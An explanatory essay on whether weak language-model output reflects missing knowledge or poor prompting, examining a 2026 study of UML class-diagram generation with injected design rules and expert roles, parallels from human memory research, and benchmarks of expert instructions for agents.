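# Missing knowledge or missing elicitation: testing weak language model output with injected rules and role-play prompts

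## Why a model may do poor work

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to a written request, called a prompt. When the text is poor, the model may lack the knowledge the task requires, or it may have the knowledge and fail to use it. The two failures can look identical, but the first requires more training or a reference text, and the second requires a better prompt. One way to tell them apart is to change the prompt and see whether the text improves.

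Suppose a programmer describes a hospital's billing to a model and asks for a class diagram, which shows the parts of a program (its classes), the data each part holds and the links between them. The description mentions inpatients, outpatients, bills and insurers. A weak answer only turns each noun into a class. An experienced designer would notice that inpatients and outpatients have a good deal in common, put the shared features in a general class called Patient, and make the two kinds of patient special cases of it. Designers call this step abstraction, and it lets a programmer later change the way the program stores patients' names by editing only one class. In *Reliability of Large Language Models for Design Synthesis*, Iftikhar and Rausch (2026) gave a hospital billing task to three models from 2024 and 2025. All three scored zero for abstraction when the prompt stated only the task.

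A prompt like that, with no added rules, role, examples or procedure, is called a default prompt, or baseline. *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation* (2026) used a typical one. The prompt told a model to "Create a UML Class Diagram of the given exercise" (UML is the standard notation for software diagrams), asked for the result as code, and included the exercise, but it didn't describe what makes a diagram good.

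Language models usually have more trouble with the relationships between classes in a UML diagram than with identifying the classes. In *UML Class Diagram Evaluation and Repair Strategies based on LLMs* (2026), the model with the best coverage included 93.6% of the core classes. But every model compared made serious errors in the relationships, and the models used general and special classes differently from experts.

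### Five causes

At least five different faults could leave the Patient class out of the billing diagram.

The model may lack the knowledge because its training included too little about abstraction or left no usable trace of it. Such a model would give a wrong or empty answer to a direct question about the principle, and it would leave out the general class whether the task concerned patients, vehicles or bank accounts. This explanation is hard to believe for a principle that every introductory textbook covers, but much more plausible for one company's private drawing conventions.

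In a recall failure, the model has stored the principle but does not retrieve it under the prompt in use. It draws the flat list of nouns, but it explains abstraction well when asked and adds the Patient class after a hint to look for what the classes share.

An application failure is harder to detect because the model can state the principle and still misuse it. It might explain abstraction correctly and then draw a diagram that makes Insurer a special case of Patient, or one that includes the Patient class but leaves the shared data duplicated in the classes below it. Only asking the model to define abstraction would not reveal this fault.

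Execution failure means the model has the right method but makes errors, or runs out of room, while carrying it out. For example, a diagram may begin with a sensible Patient class, but later the code links InPatient to it twice, omits a class that an earlier line relied on, or breaks off. Iftikhar and Rausch found duplicate and circular links in some of their diagrams. These could be execution errors or misapplied principles, and it is often impossible to tell which from the finished diagram alone. Shortening the task helps distinguish them, because errors caused by its length should become rarer.

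Finally, the request may not have said what the scorer wanted. A flat diagram is a reasonable reply to a request for a diagram that mentions no other purpose, and it may even be the better design for a small program that nobody will extend. Iftikhar and Rausch kept design principles out of their task descriptions because real requirements rarely name them, then scored each diagram against an expert's reference design. Both choices are defensible, but together they mean that a model can score zero because it read the task differently. If that is the cause, the model should include the general class when asked for a design "that will be easy to extend", even if the request names no principle.

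These causes can occur together, and other lists are possible. *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), written for social scientists, divides failures by whether the limit lies in all language models, the particular model, its alignment, or how the researcher asks. Alignment is the later training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harmful output, and it can cause a refusal or a distorted answer on a task the model could easily do. This matters more for research on racial stereotypes, one of the paper's examples, than for hospital bills.

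### What rules add and what a role adds

The main controls are two changes to the prompt. Rule injection means adding the principles or procedure of good work to the prompt, for instance "put features that several classes share into one general class". Role-play priming means telling the model to act as a certain person, usually an expert ("you are a senior software architect"), without giving it new facts about the task.

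An injected rule about abstraction can supply the principle to a model that never learned it, or remind a model that learned it but failed to retrieve it. The role sentence contains no design principle, so it can serve as a reminder but can't supply missing knowledge. It may also hint at the standard the scorer has in mind, since people ask a senior architect for a different sort of drawing than they would ask a typist for.

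If the role alone reliably brings out the Patient class, the model must already have had the principle. If only the rule brings it out, the rule either taught the model something or reminded it more specifically than the role did, since "senior software architect" covers everything architects do and the rule names one habit. A role that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence of missing knowledge. When a clear rule changes nothing, there is stronger evidence of a different problem. Neither missing knowledge nor failed recall explains the flat diagram well, because the prompt states the principle. More likely causes are a failure to apply the principle, a failure in execution, or a mismatch between the rule and the scoring.

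Iftikhar and Rausch put both the rule and the role in one prompt, so an improvement can't be attributed to either one. They said they wanted to test whether earlier models had fallen short through "lack of architectural exposure, rather than capability". But "exposure" doesn't distinguish between teaching a model something new and reminding it of something it already knows, and a rule can do either.

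Two further controls help a tester tell missing knowledge from missing elicitation. Self-written rules are rules that the model writes and then receives in its prompt. They can be as specific as an expert's but add no outside knowledge. A placebo prompt is added text of similar length and form with no useful content. It measures the effect of extra text alone, which a tester might otherwise credit to the rules or the role.

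### Precedents in the study of human memory

Psychologists had to distinguish missing knowledge from unused knowledge in people long before anyone had to do so in models. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, played recorded word lists to high-school students and analysed the answers of 929 of them. Each list gave category names, such as "crimes", each followed by one or more words in that category, such as "treason" and "theft". Half the students then received an answer booklet that listed the category names, and half received numbered blank lines. The names helped most on the 48-word list with one word per category, where students recalled about 35 words with them and about 16 without. Both halves of each class had heard the same list under the same conditions, so they began the test with the same material in memory, and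 the difference had to come from retrieval.

A second test supported this reading. Students who had first worked from blank lines now also received the category names, and they recalled clearly more than before on eight of the nine lists. Students who had the names from the start averaged 21.2 words both times, so a second attempt alone did not improve recall. Tulving and Pearlstone concluded that one cannot infer what is in a person's memory from what they recall under one set of conditions.

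The experiment also included a check for guessing, a concern that applies directly to rule injection. A student who reads "four-footed animals" might guess "cow" without remembering hearing it. On one list where the cues helped only modestly, students with cues wrote down 3.1 more words than students without them. Based on how often people produce the listed words when they hear only the category, guessing should have added about 0.16 correct words. The actual gain was 1.7. Rule injection has no such easy check because the rule about shared features contains the whole principle, whereas the category name does not contain the word "cow".

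In the experiment, cues helped students reach more categories, but students recalled an average of 2.32 words from each category they reached, with or without cues. A reminder may likewise get a model to attempt a category without making it better at choosing what belongs there.

The developmental psychologist John Flavell's distinction between production and mediation deficiencies is closer to the one between recall and application. *Memory Strategies in Learning* (Brown and Campione, 1977) describes a child with a production deficiency as one who does not use a helpful strategy, such as repeating the items of a list, until told to, but then uses it and remembers more. A child with a mediation deficiency uses the strategy when told to but remembers no more than before. Giving the instruction therefore shows which deficiency a child has, much as injecting a rule does for a model. Early training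 studies pointed mostly to production deficiencies. *Skills, Plans, and Self-Regulation* (Brown and DeLoache, 1977) attributes the rarity of mediation deficiencies to the small number of strategies studied.

Even whether young children use a strategy unprompted turned out to depend on the conditions. In 1966 Flavell, Beach and Chinsky asked 60 children to remember the order in which an experimenter pointed at pictures. During a delay each child wore a toy space helmet with the visor down, while an observer trained in lip-reading watched for the names of the pictures. Only 10% of the five-year-olds named any pictures. Elliott, Morey and colleagues (2021), in *Multilab Direct Replication of Flavell, Beach, and Chinsky (1966)*, repeated the experiment with 977 children in 17 laboratories, and 76% of the five-year-olds named at least one. Seven-year-olds still named pictures more often. Longer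 sessions may account for part of the change, because they gave the children more chances to speak. Telling children to name the pictures improved their recall, but those who had named them unprompted still did better on average, so an instruction to use a strategy evidently does not make up the whole difference between children who use it unprompted and those who don't.

Brown and DeLoache criticized earlier psychologists for explaining young children's poor recall by a limited memory "capacity", which was "merely a restatement of the data". Saying that a model cannot do abstraction, when the only evidence is a flat diagram, also just restates the data. Brown and DeLoache objected too that the usual experiment labelled some children nonproducers without showing what those children were doing instead. A score of zero for abstraction likewise doesn't show what the model was doing instead.

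The comparison is cleaner with models than with students in one respect. Tulving and Pearlstone had to compare two groups of students, but a tester can give both prompts to the same model. The model's parameters stay fixed and it carries nothing over from one trial to the next, so any difference comes from the prompt or from random variation in the output, which the tester can estimate with repeated runs.

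The comparison between models and people is weaker in other respects. Tulving and Pearlstone knew that the students had heard each word a few minutes earlier, but a tester of models seldom knows what the training text contained, let alone what the model retained from it. Added text can also change a model's output without reminding it of anything. Argyle and colleagues note that reordering the text or using seemingly equivalent wording can have a substantial effect. Children can also keep what they learn, so it was informative when Brown and Campione found that many dropped a trained strategy once nobody told them to use it, and that few carried it over to new situations. A prompt leaves a model's parameters unchanged, so its effect ends when the tester removes it, whatever caused the original failure.

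### Capability and elicitation

A capability is what a model can do under a stated range of conditions, rather than what it does under one prompt. The conditions include the wording of the request, the number of attempts and the length allowed for the answer. The claim "this model cannot design" is therefore incomplete until it states the conditions, as "this model produces no general classes under a default prompt" does.

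*Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, puts the point formally for questions with known answers. Let Q be all the question-and-answer pairs that express one piece of knowledge, and T the smaller set that a tester actually tries. P(a|q) is the probability that the model gives the right answer a to the question q, and ε is a pass mark. The survey then distinguishes three cases:

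- The knowledge is robust to phrasing if P(a|q) > ε for every pair in T.
- It is sensitive to phrasing if P(a|q) > ε for at least one pair in Q, while P(a|q) < ε for at least one pair in T.
- The model lacks it if P(a|q) < ε for every pair in Q.

The definition of lacking covers every phrasing in Q, and no tester can try them all. A single reliable success therefore refutes a claim of absence, while failures only make absence more likely, and do so faster when the phrasings differ widely. Argyle and colleagues likewise say that one success is enough to demonstrate a potential capacity, but one failure is not enough to deny it.

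Applying the formula to design work instead of quiz questions requires caution for two reasons. If a prompt contains the answer, the model will succeed whether or not it had stored that answer, so adding rules to a prompt cannot count as just rephrasing the question. A model could also pass every question about abstraction and still draw the flat diagram, because the formula only covers whether it can state a principle, not whether it can use one.

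Elicitation is whatever a tester does, by prompting or otherwise, to get a model to show an ability it already has. Giving the model a role is elicitation in this sense, and so is having it write its own rule. An expert's rule is elicitation only so far as it prompts the model to use knowledge it already has. Any new content in the rule is instruction, and the better diagram that follows is then partly the work of whoever wrote the rule. Argyle and colleagues warn against blaming the prompt for a fault in the model, since a researcher who does so may keep rewriting the prompt without getting a better result.

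## An experiment on software design diagrams

The hospital billing task comes from an experiment that Iftikhar and Rausch, software engineering researchers at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany, published in April 2026. They wanted to know whether a model can design software or only do what they call diagram translation, which is turning nouns into classes and verbs into links. In the harder job, which they call design synthesis, the model reads a description of how a hospital runs and must work out what structure its software needs, although the description names no design principle.

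Their other task, which they rated as more complex, was a network of weather sensors that must respond to events. For each task a doctoral student in model-driven engineering drew a reference diagram, and an expert with industrial experience reviewed it. The reference diagrams used four design ideas, and the experiment measured how often the models used them too:

- Abstraction calls for the general Patient class in the hospital task, and for a general Sensor class, covering rain gauges and thermometers, in the other.
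- Encapsulation keeps a class's data private, so that the rest of the program can reach it only through operations that the class provides.
- The Strategy pattern gives each interchangeable way of doing a job its own class behind a common interface, so that a hospital can bill an insurer, the government or the patient without changes elsewhere in the program.
- The Observer pattern makes an object notify a list of dependents whenever it changes, as a weather station might notify every system that displays its readings.

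These ideas take very different amounts of work to show in UML. Encapsulation requires a minus sign before each piece of data. Abstraction requires at least one class that the description may not mention. The Strategy pattern requires five classes in the hospital reference, plus the right links between them.

### The three prompts

The first prompt was the default one. The control prompt combined rules with a role and had three parts. The first part, which Iftikhar and Rausch call priming, gave the model a role and set out design principles from the literature. The second part stated the task. The third part, the "decorator", contained expert advice on formatting and on modelling relationships, and an instruction to the model to check its own work.

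The stated purpose of the whole prompt was to separate lack of exposure to design rules from lack of capability. In a 2025 workshop abstract, *Evaluating and Enhancing Large Language Models in Generating UML Class Diagram*, the same two researchers had given a more modest reason. They called the prompt with rules a "fairness baseline" because most earlier studies expected models to follow design principles without giving them any rules. That argument is sound, since a model can hardly be faulted for missing a standard that nobody stated, but separating exposure from capability is much harder to do with one prompt.

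The third method, preference-based prompting, was the paper's own proposal. It kept the design rules and added five worked examples from other domains. Each example contained a task, a worse solution, a better solution and a label showing which solution a human preferred. OpenAI's o1-mini wrote the tasks and the worse solutions after a conversation about good design, and human experts wrote the better solutions. The paper reports that o1-mini's diagrams were still poor after that conversation, which hints that it failed to apply the principles, but gives no scores for them. The paper describes the method as training the model to recognise good designs, but the examples are only included in the prompt.

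They ran all three methods on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They wrote three paraphrases of each of the two tasks and ran every combination of paraphrase, model and method ten times, which produced 540 diagrams.

### How they scored the diagrams

One score compares the elements of a diagram with those of the reference. Let TP be the number of elements that match the reference, FP the number that the reference lacks, and FN the number that the model left out. Then:

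- Precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference has six classes and a model draws ten, four of which match. Precision is 0.4, recall is 0.67 and F1 is 0.5. Iftikhar and Rausch calculated these figures separately for relationships, abstract classes and concrete classes. Abstract classes are general ones like Patient that exist only to have special cases, and concrete classes are the rest. They acknowledge that F1 does not fully capture design intent, since a model can match many classes and still miss the design's purpose.

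They therefore also scored each diagram by hand against a checklist. For each principle, a diagram got 1 if it followed the principle, 0.5 if it followed it partly and 0 if it didn't. The principle adherence score is the total divided by the number of principles checked, and the pattern emergence score is calculated the same way for patterns.

The last measure, the stability index, concerns consistency:

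SI = 1 / (1 + σ²_prompt + σ²_run)

Here σ²_prompt is the variance across paraphrases and σ²_run is the variance across repeated runs. A value of 1 means the scores did not vary. The paper does not specify which score goes into the formula. If the score lies between 0 and 1, neither variance can exceed 0.25 (taking variance as the average squared distance from the mean), so the index can't fall below about 0.67. Although 0.77 looks high, it is therefore quite low.

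GPT-4o-mini had a stability index of 1 under the default prompt, but it scored zero for both principles and both patterns on every paraphrase. Its F1 figures are identical to four decimal places across all three paraphrases, which is surprising for a model sampling with some randomness. Iftikhar and Rausch take this as a sign that its errors are systematic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a stability index of 0.77 by default and 1 with either of the other prompts. They report that its designs were very similar when the wording stayed the same but changed when the wording changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash's index stayed at about 0.91 throughout.

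### What the models drew

The table below adds up the checklist scores. Each combination is one model on one paraphrase of one task, with scores averaged over ten runs. Most rows cover 18 combinations, but the Observer pattern row covers only nine because the hospital reference does not use that pattern.

| Design idea | Combinations | Default prompt | Rules and role | Rules plus examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
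| Encapsulation | 18 | 9.5 | 15 | 18 |
| Abstraction | 18 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Strategy pattern | 18 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Observer pattern | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Encapsulation averaged 0.53 by default, 0.83 with rules, and 1.0 with both rules and examples. In the same three conditions, abstraction averaged 0.06, 0 and 0.33, and the two patterns together scored 3, 1 and 9 out of a possible 27.

GPT-4o-mini accounts for most of the gain in encapsulation. It never made data private under the default prompt. With the rules, it did so on all three hospital paraphrases but none of the sensor paraphrases, and with the examples, it did so on every paraphrase of both tasks. Missing knowledge is a poor explanation for the sensor result with the rules, since the prompt stated the principles and the model had followed the encapsulation principle on the hospital task.

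The only default success in abstraction came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which averaged a full score of 1 over ten runs on one paraphrase of the sensor task but scored 0 on the other two. A model that reliably draws a general class from a plain description already has the principle in some usable form, so missing knowledge can't explain its zeros on the other wordings. The first wording probably made the shared class easier to identify. With the rules added, this success disappeared, and the model's F1 for concrete classes on that paraphrase fell from 0.63 to 0.10.

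With examples, every model managed some abstraction, but on only one of the two tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash got full marks on all three paraphrases of the sensor task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got half marks on the sensor task, and GPT-4o-mini got half marks on the hospital task. Each scored zero on the other task. A model that had learned the principle from the examples should have used it on both.

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored fully for the Strategy pattern on all three hospital paraphrases without rules or examples. Under the rules it kept the pattern on only one paraphrase, and with the examples it produced it on all three again. The other two models produced the pattern only after seeing examples. Gemini's default success is puzzling because the hospital reference builds the pattern around a general class called BillingStrategy, and the same Gemini diagrams matched almost none of the reference's abstract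 classes. The scorers may have accepted an equivalent structure under other names. That would be reasonable, but it would mean that the checklist and the F1 scores measure different things.

None of the 270 sensor diagrams used the Observer pattern. Iftikhar and Rausch conclude that current models reach a limit when they must infer a structure from a system's behavior. But they describe the injected text as general design principles and expert advice, and their description doesn't mention patterns. If the text contained no rule about notifying dependents, the control didn't test whether a model could use the Observer pattern after reading about it.

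### Where the text and the tables differ

Iftikhar and Rausch report "minimal differences" between the default prompt and the rules for most models. This is fair for abstraction and the patterns but wrong for encapsulation, where the average rose by 0.3. It also understates the improvement on the hospital task's concrete classes, where F1 rose in eight of the nine combinations of model and paraphrase and stayed level in the ninth. Four of those gains were small, such as GPT-4o-mini's rise from 0.40 to 0.47. The four large gains were Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rise from 0 to 0.47 on one paraphrase and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rises of more than 0.2 on all three.

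They also write that Gemini 2.5 Flash got worse under the rules, perhaps because dense instructions overloaded it. The loss of the Strategy pattern supports the claim that it got worse. The results for the hospital's concrete classes seem to contradict that claim directly, since Gemini's F1 rose from about 0.05 to 0.37 on one paraphrase and to about 0.28 and 0.27 on the others.

However, the figure of 0.05 is probably a mistake. It comes from a recall of 0.5 and a precision of about 0.025. The hospital reference lists six concrete classes, so three must have matched, and at that precision the diagram would have about 118 concrete classes, far too many for a billing system. The same figure would result if someone added up the unmatched classes over all ten runs but counted the matched ones for a single run. Each diagram would then have had about 11 or 12 unmatched classes, which is close to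 what the printed figures imply for Gemini under the rules. If so, Gemini's default F1 was about 0.29, and the rules helped a little on one paraphrase and made little difference on the other two. Iftikhar and Rausch's description of the results would then be more accurate than their table.

At least one other entry contains an error. For Gemini's relationships on one sensor paraphrase, the table gives a precision of 0.21, a recall of 0.56 and an F1 of 0.15, but that precision and recall give an F1 of 0.31.

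Two of their other conclusions also need correcting. With examples, GPT-4o-mini scores 7.5 out of 12 on the checklist, level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and behind Gemini 2.5 Flash at 9, so it is not the best follower of design principles, as they conclude. With examples, the models' score for the Strategy pattern fell from 7.5 out of 9 on the hospital task to 1.5 on the harder sensor task, but their score for abstraction rose from 1.5 to 4.5, so performance did not decline across the board as they say. A general Sensor class may be easier to think of than a general Patient class, however complex the whole system is.

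### Weaknesses of the design

The control changes too many things at once. The gain in encapsulation could come from the stated principle, the role, the formatting advice or the self-check. The formatting advice may well be the cause, because marking data as private is partly notation. Separate prompts for each ingredient would have shown which one mattered. Bundling them also makes failures harder to interpret, because the effects of a useful rule and distracting formatting advice can cancel out, leaving no visible change.

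The examples have a related problem, because Iftikhar and Rausch added them on top of the rules. The comparison shows what examples contribute to a prompt that already has rules, but not whether they would have done as well alone. Their benefit could also have more than one explanation, since an expert's diagram can remind a model of abstraction, teach it what the scorers mean by abstraction, or give it a shape to copy.

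Each task had only one reference diagram, but competent designers can disagree about how to design a billing system. One might record inpatient or outpatient status as data in a single Patient class. *Solving Is Not Drawing* (2026) describes the same problem in tests on geometry diagrams, where a model may lose marks unfairly for taking a valid route that differs from the reference. Its experiments therefore include a second condition in which the model also receives the full reference solution. A similar condition here would have separated models that could not draw the reference design from models that had chosen another one.

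Scores also depend on what is counted. In *OODEval*, Xiao, Dong and colleagues (2026) built an automatic score for class diagrams and tuned its weights to agree as closely as possible with instructors' marks on students' work. The best fit put 0.81 of the weight on classes and 0.19 on relationships. With those weights, a missing link between Patient and InPatient would lower the score only slightly, whereas it could lead to a zero on the hospital task's checklist.

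Iftikhar and Rausch also did the checklist scoring themselves, though they were comparing their own method with its rivals. They don't mention hiding from the scorers which prompt had produced which diagram. An outside expert reviewed the reference diagrams and the list of principles, which helps, but deciding whether a diagram "partially" follows a principle still depends a good deal on the scorer's judgment. The 540 diagrams come from only two tasks and three models, and more runs of the hospital task wouldn't show whether the results hold for a library or a bank.

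Nobody asked the models about the principles, which is the biggest gap in the experiment for the question of missing knowledge. A model that can explain the Observer pattern, or produce it when asked by name, has a different problem from one that can't. *Using LLMs in Software Design* (2026), a study of how developers use models, describes a developer who asked for help with a class containing a large conditional block. The model identified a violation of a design principle and proposed the Strategy pattern as part of the solution, so tangled code is evidently a stronger cue than a description of a hospital.

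In *Strategies for Guiding LLMs to Use Software Design Patterns*, Kjellberg, Fotrousi and Staron (2026) came closer to a direct test, using code and a simpler pattern, the Singleton. A Singleton is a class that allows only one instance of itself, which suits something like a program's log. They gave 13 models 164 Java programming problems. With a default request, every model scored 0 out of 100 for producing Singletons. They then added one sentence saying the main class should follow the Singleton pattern, without explaining what that is. GPT-4o-mini, which had scored zero on every design idea under the default prompt in the class-diagram study, rose to 99.8, and GPT-5 mini rose to 98.6.

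The name alone was enough to get the models to write a Singleton, so the knowledge must have been in them already. The default scores of zero were not failures, since none of the 164 problems called for a Singleton. The models also had up to ten attempts, with a repeated reminder after each, so the scores show what they could reach with repeated prompting. Even so, some did poorly. Code Llama, an older coding model, reached only 14.2, partly because it often wrote prose instead of code. Singleton is also an easy case, because a script can check its three features inside one class, whereas Strategy and Observer depend on several classes working together. Kjellberg and colleagues plan to test those two patterns next.

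The same experiment gives reason for caution about default prompts in general. GPT-4o-mini's code passed the functional tests on only 4.3% of the problems at first and on about 60% after the request for a Singleton. Using a Singleton does not make a program more correct, so the improvement more likely came from other differences in the second request, which also included the opening lines of the class and allowed retries.

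### Newer models and larger sets of tasks

GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024 and were already old when the class-diagram study appeared. GPT-4o-mini was also small and cheap even for its time. When Xiao and colleagues tested 29 models on 50 design tasks, GPT-4o-mini did worse than Gemma 3 4B, an open model with only four billion parameters. Their best models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, came close to the average undergraduate in a collection of 940 student solutions but stayed well below the best students. The models struggled with methods and relationships rather than with valid notation, which stopped being the main obstacle early on. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026), a literature review, describes a study in which even GPT-3.5 consistently produced sequence diagrams, another UML type, without syntax errors.

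Results with newer models are better. In *Class Model Generation from Requirements using Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Koe and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking and a small Llama model to generate class diagrams from eight sets of requirements. Two human experts gave GPT-5's diagrams an average of 3.9 out of 5 for both completeness and correctness, and 4.6 for using the same terms as the requirements. The ratings dropped to about 3 for a pacemaker with 187 requirements.

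The prompt gave these models a lot of help, however. It cast the model as a senior software architect, led it through five steps, included an example and told it to "use inheritance where appropriate", which nearly states the abstraction principle. Nguyen and colleagues added this structure because open-ended instructions had often produced incomplete diagrams and invalid code, but they did not score a default prompt for comparison. The experts also had no reference diagram, and their form had no item for general classes, so GPT-5 could have earned high marks with a flat but complete design.

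*Towards Standardized Evaluation in Automated Domain Modeling* (Seibert, 2026), from the same institute as Iftikhar and Rausch, assembles 53 tasks with reference diagrams. The best F1 scores on the larger group of 45 tasks were 0.75 for classes and 0.70 for relationships, both from the Chinese model GLM-5.1. These scores can't be compared with the much lower F1 scores for the hospital and the sensors, because the tasks and matching methods differ. The automatic metric is also rough. Its correlation with expert ratings was only 0.42 for both classes and relationships, and it consistently overrated relationships.

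The comparison between prompts is more useful. Seibert gave GLM-5.1 and another Chinese model, Kimi K2, two prompts from earlier studies. On the 45 tasks, changing the prompt moved the class score by 0.05 to 0.09, about as much as changing the model. Both prompts mentioned inheritance and specified an output format, so neither was a bare default prompt.

Feedback after a first draft can also recover missing structure. *UML Class Diagram Evaluation and Repair Strategies based on LLMs* describes three ways to repair diagrams drawn by GPT-4, o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1: reinforcing the model's memory, injecting outside knowledge, and sending back defects detected by a program. On average, the repairs fixed 69% of the problems with inheritance, the link between a general class and its special cases, but only 46% of those with other relationships. The sample was small, with three projects and one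 original diagram per model for each. Still, a model that adds the right general class after someone points out a defect could evidently draw it, and may have omitted it from the first draft because it doesn't routinely look for one.

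## What happens when rules are written into the prompt

With rules in the prompt, models in the class-diagram experiment kept data private more often but still did not draw general classes. The experiment had only two tasks, too few to show which result is more typical. Larger experiments on other kinds of work show that well-chosen instructions usually help, often by a lot, and that much of the improvement has little to do with the model's knowledge.

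A rule may teach a model something, remind it of what it already knows, or just clarify what the scoring requires. For example, the rule "put a minus sign before private data" can raise a model's score for encapsulation even if the model already understood private data and had only left out the sign.

Rules can also make the work worse. A model that follows a rule to explain its reasoning will fail a test that accepts only bare code. Extra text uses up space and time, which matters most when the model has a fixed number of steps. A model may also apply a good rule where it doesn't fit. If told to put shared features in a general class, it might create one for Patient and Insurer because both have an address. Several of these effects can occur at once, and the score reflects only their combined effect.

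### Expert instructions on 87 tasks

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how expert instructions affect agents, which are language models that can run commands and edit files. The 87 tasks included analysing river data, building spreadsheets and detecting intrusions in computer networks. Each task came with one or more "skills", which are folders containing a file of written instructions and sometimes scripts, templates or reference documents. A skill can therefore go well beyond rule injection, since a model can run a script without understanding it.

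The researchers ran every task with and without its skills in 18 configurations. A configuration is a model combined with an agent program, such as Codex or Claude Code, that connects the model to files and commands. Three attempts at each task gave 9,396 runs in total, and a script marked each run as a pass or fail.

The average pass rate rose from 33.9% without skills to 50.5% with them, a gain of 16.6 points. All 18 configurations improved, with gains of 4.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and 25.7 for GLM 5.1. With skills, the weak model MiniMax M2.7 passed 34.9% of the time, slightly more often than GLM 5.1 did without them.

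Gains in points are hard to compare, because a model that already passes half the tasks has less room to improve. Li and colleagues therefore also report the normalized gain:

g = (p_with − p_without) / (1 − p_without)

Here p_with and p_without are the pass rates with and without skills, so g is the share of the possible improvement that the skills achieved. GPT-5.5 in Codex went from 0.468 to 0.665, a gain of 0.197 out of a possible 0.532, which gives a g of 0.37, or 37%. MiniMax M3 gained more percentage points, 23.3 against 19.7, but it started from 29.7% and had more room to improve, so its normalized gain was lower, at 33%. The average over all configurations was 25.5%.

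The benefit also varied by field, from 28.8 points in natural science to 9.7 in mathematics and operations research. Media production gained 24.1 points, cybersecurity 18.9, industrial systems 15.7, finance 14.2, office work 12.6 and software engineering 11.6. Li and colleagues suggest that training text covers programming and mathematics well but specialised procedures poorly.

If so, the differences would be evidence of missing knowledge. But they did not measure what the training text covered, and the pass rates without skills don't fit the explanation very well. Without skills, agents passed more often in natural science (42.0%) than in software engineering (37.6%). Each field also had only 5 to 16 tasks, so one task with a very large gain could raise a field's average by several points.

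### What the instructions contributed

The comparison would be worthless if the skills contained the answers, so Li and colleagues had contributors write each skill for a whole class of problems, independently of the test task. The task descriptions never named the skill to use. An automatic check rejected any skill that contained file names, numbers, commands or outputs specific to the solution, and a reviewer then spent at least half an hour on each submission.

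They also rejected tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference and took skills only from the top quarter by quality. Both choices make sense for studying how skills work, but they mean the 16.6-point gain is an estimate for tasks that suit written instructions. The average gain on ordinary work with ordinary instructions is probably smaller.

In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue that the skills still come close to spelling out the solutions. In one task, an agent must find the days when measuring stations recorded flooding. One skill explains how to download the water levels, another gives the exact web address of the flood thresholds, and a third contains code for counting flood days.

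They repeated the experiment on 84 of the tasks, using skills that fitted less well. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 35.4% of the time with no skills and 51.2% with the original ones. When they removed the original skills and had the model search a collection of about 34,000 others, it passed only 38.4% of the time. Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5 did slightly worse with skills from this collection than with none, but the difference was two points or less and may be chance. Most of the benefit evidently came from instructions that fitted the task closely.

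Even a close fit doesn't show whether an instruction gave the model new knowledge or led it to use knowledge it already had. In another SkillsBench task, agents had to use water flow records to identify river stations at risk of flooding. Without the skill, they improvised a statistical method, and 1.9% of runs passed. The skill named the method the US Geological Survey uses, the log-Pearson type III distribution, and explained how to apply it, which raised the pass rate to 68.5%. The method is in standard hydrology textbooks, so the models may well have known it but not used it without the skill. Asking them directly how the Survey estimates floods would help settle this.

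Other instructions mostly clarified the request. Li and colleagues looked for common features in the skills for the ten tasks with the largest gains. Some skills stated the exact file format that the marking script inspected, and others stated a property of the result that it tested. They advise authors to concentrate on "verifier-facing detail an agent cannot infer". Without such details, even an agent that knows the field well may fail because the task description is incomplete.

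### Knowledge and calculation

Because a skill can contain both advice and working code, the gain in SkillsBench could come from either. Bek, Bok and Sun (2026), in *Knowledge or Calculator*, separated the two on 12 kinds of investment task, such as building a portfolio under a client's restrictions or estimating its losses in a market shock. Each agent received only written documents, only scripts and other software tools, both, or neither, and had 12 turns to finish a task. The table gives the average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for eight models. The researchers left out a ninth model, Phi-4, because it ran out of turns every time.

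| Task | Neither | Documents only | Tools only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 kinds of task | 0.366 | 0.422 | 0.561 | 0.528 |
| Identifying a portfolio's risks | 0.023 | 0.382 | 0.029 | 0.332 |
| Estimating losses in a shock | 0.017 | 0.086 | 0.469 | 0.281 |
| Building a portfolio under restrictions | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.629 | 0.505 |

Documents alone added 5.6 points and tools alone added 19.5. If the effects were independent, both together would have added 25.1 points, but they added only 16.2, less than tools alone. Bek and colleagues explain that finding and reading documents used up turns the agents needed for calculation. The agents with both resources also had to reach the tools by a less direct route, which may account for part of the loss.

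The large effect of the tools suggests execution failure. In pilot runs, models often chose the right kind of calculation but could not pass a table of 900 numbers to another program without altering some digits. A script that handles the numbers itself removes this problem without teaching the model any finance. Some of the gain in SkillsBench may have the same cause, since its skills could include scripts too.

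The documents improved scores most clearly in identifying risks, but most of that gain came from telling the models which labels the marking script accepted. The script recognised only four labels for risks, and the document listed all four. When Bek and colleagues tried the documents in a second agent program, the share of answers outside the four labels fell from 85% to 34%. They later corrected several faults in the scoring, including the requirement that labels match exactly. The gain from complete skills on this task then fell from 37.6 points to 7.9, averaged over the six models that had no severe technical problems.

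### Instructions that models write for themselves

If rules the model writes for itself work as well as an expert's, the model already had the necessary knowledge. If they don't, that does not prove the knowledge was missing, although SkillsBench seems at first to support that conclusion.

Li and colleagues tested self-written skills in three configurations. An agent first read the task and wrote a skill for it, under instructions not to solve the task itself. A fresh session then attempted the task with only that skill. The results were worse than with no skill at all:

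| Model | No skill | Self-written skill | Expert skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
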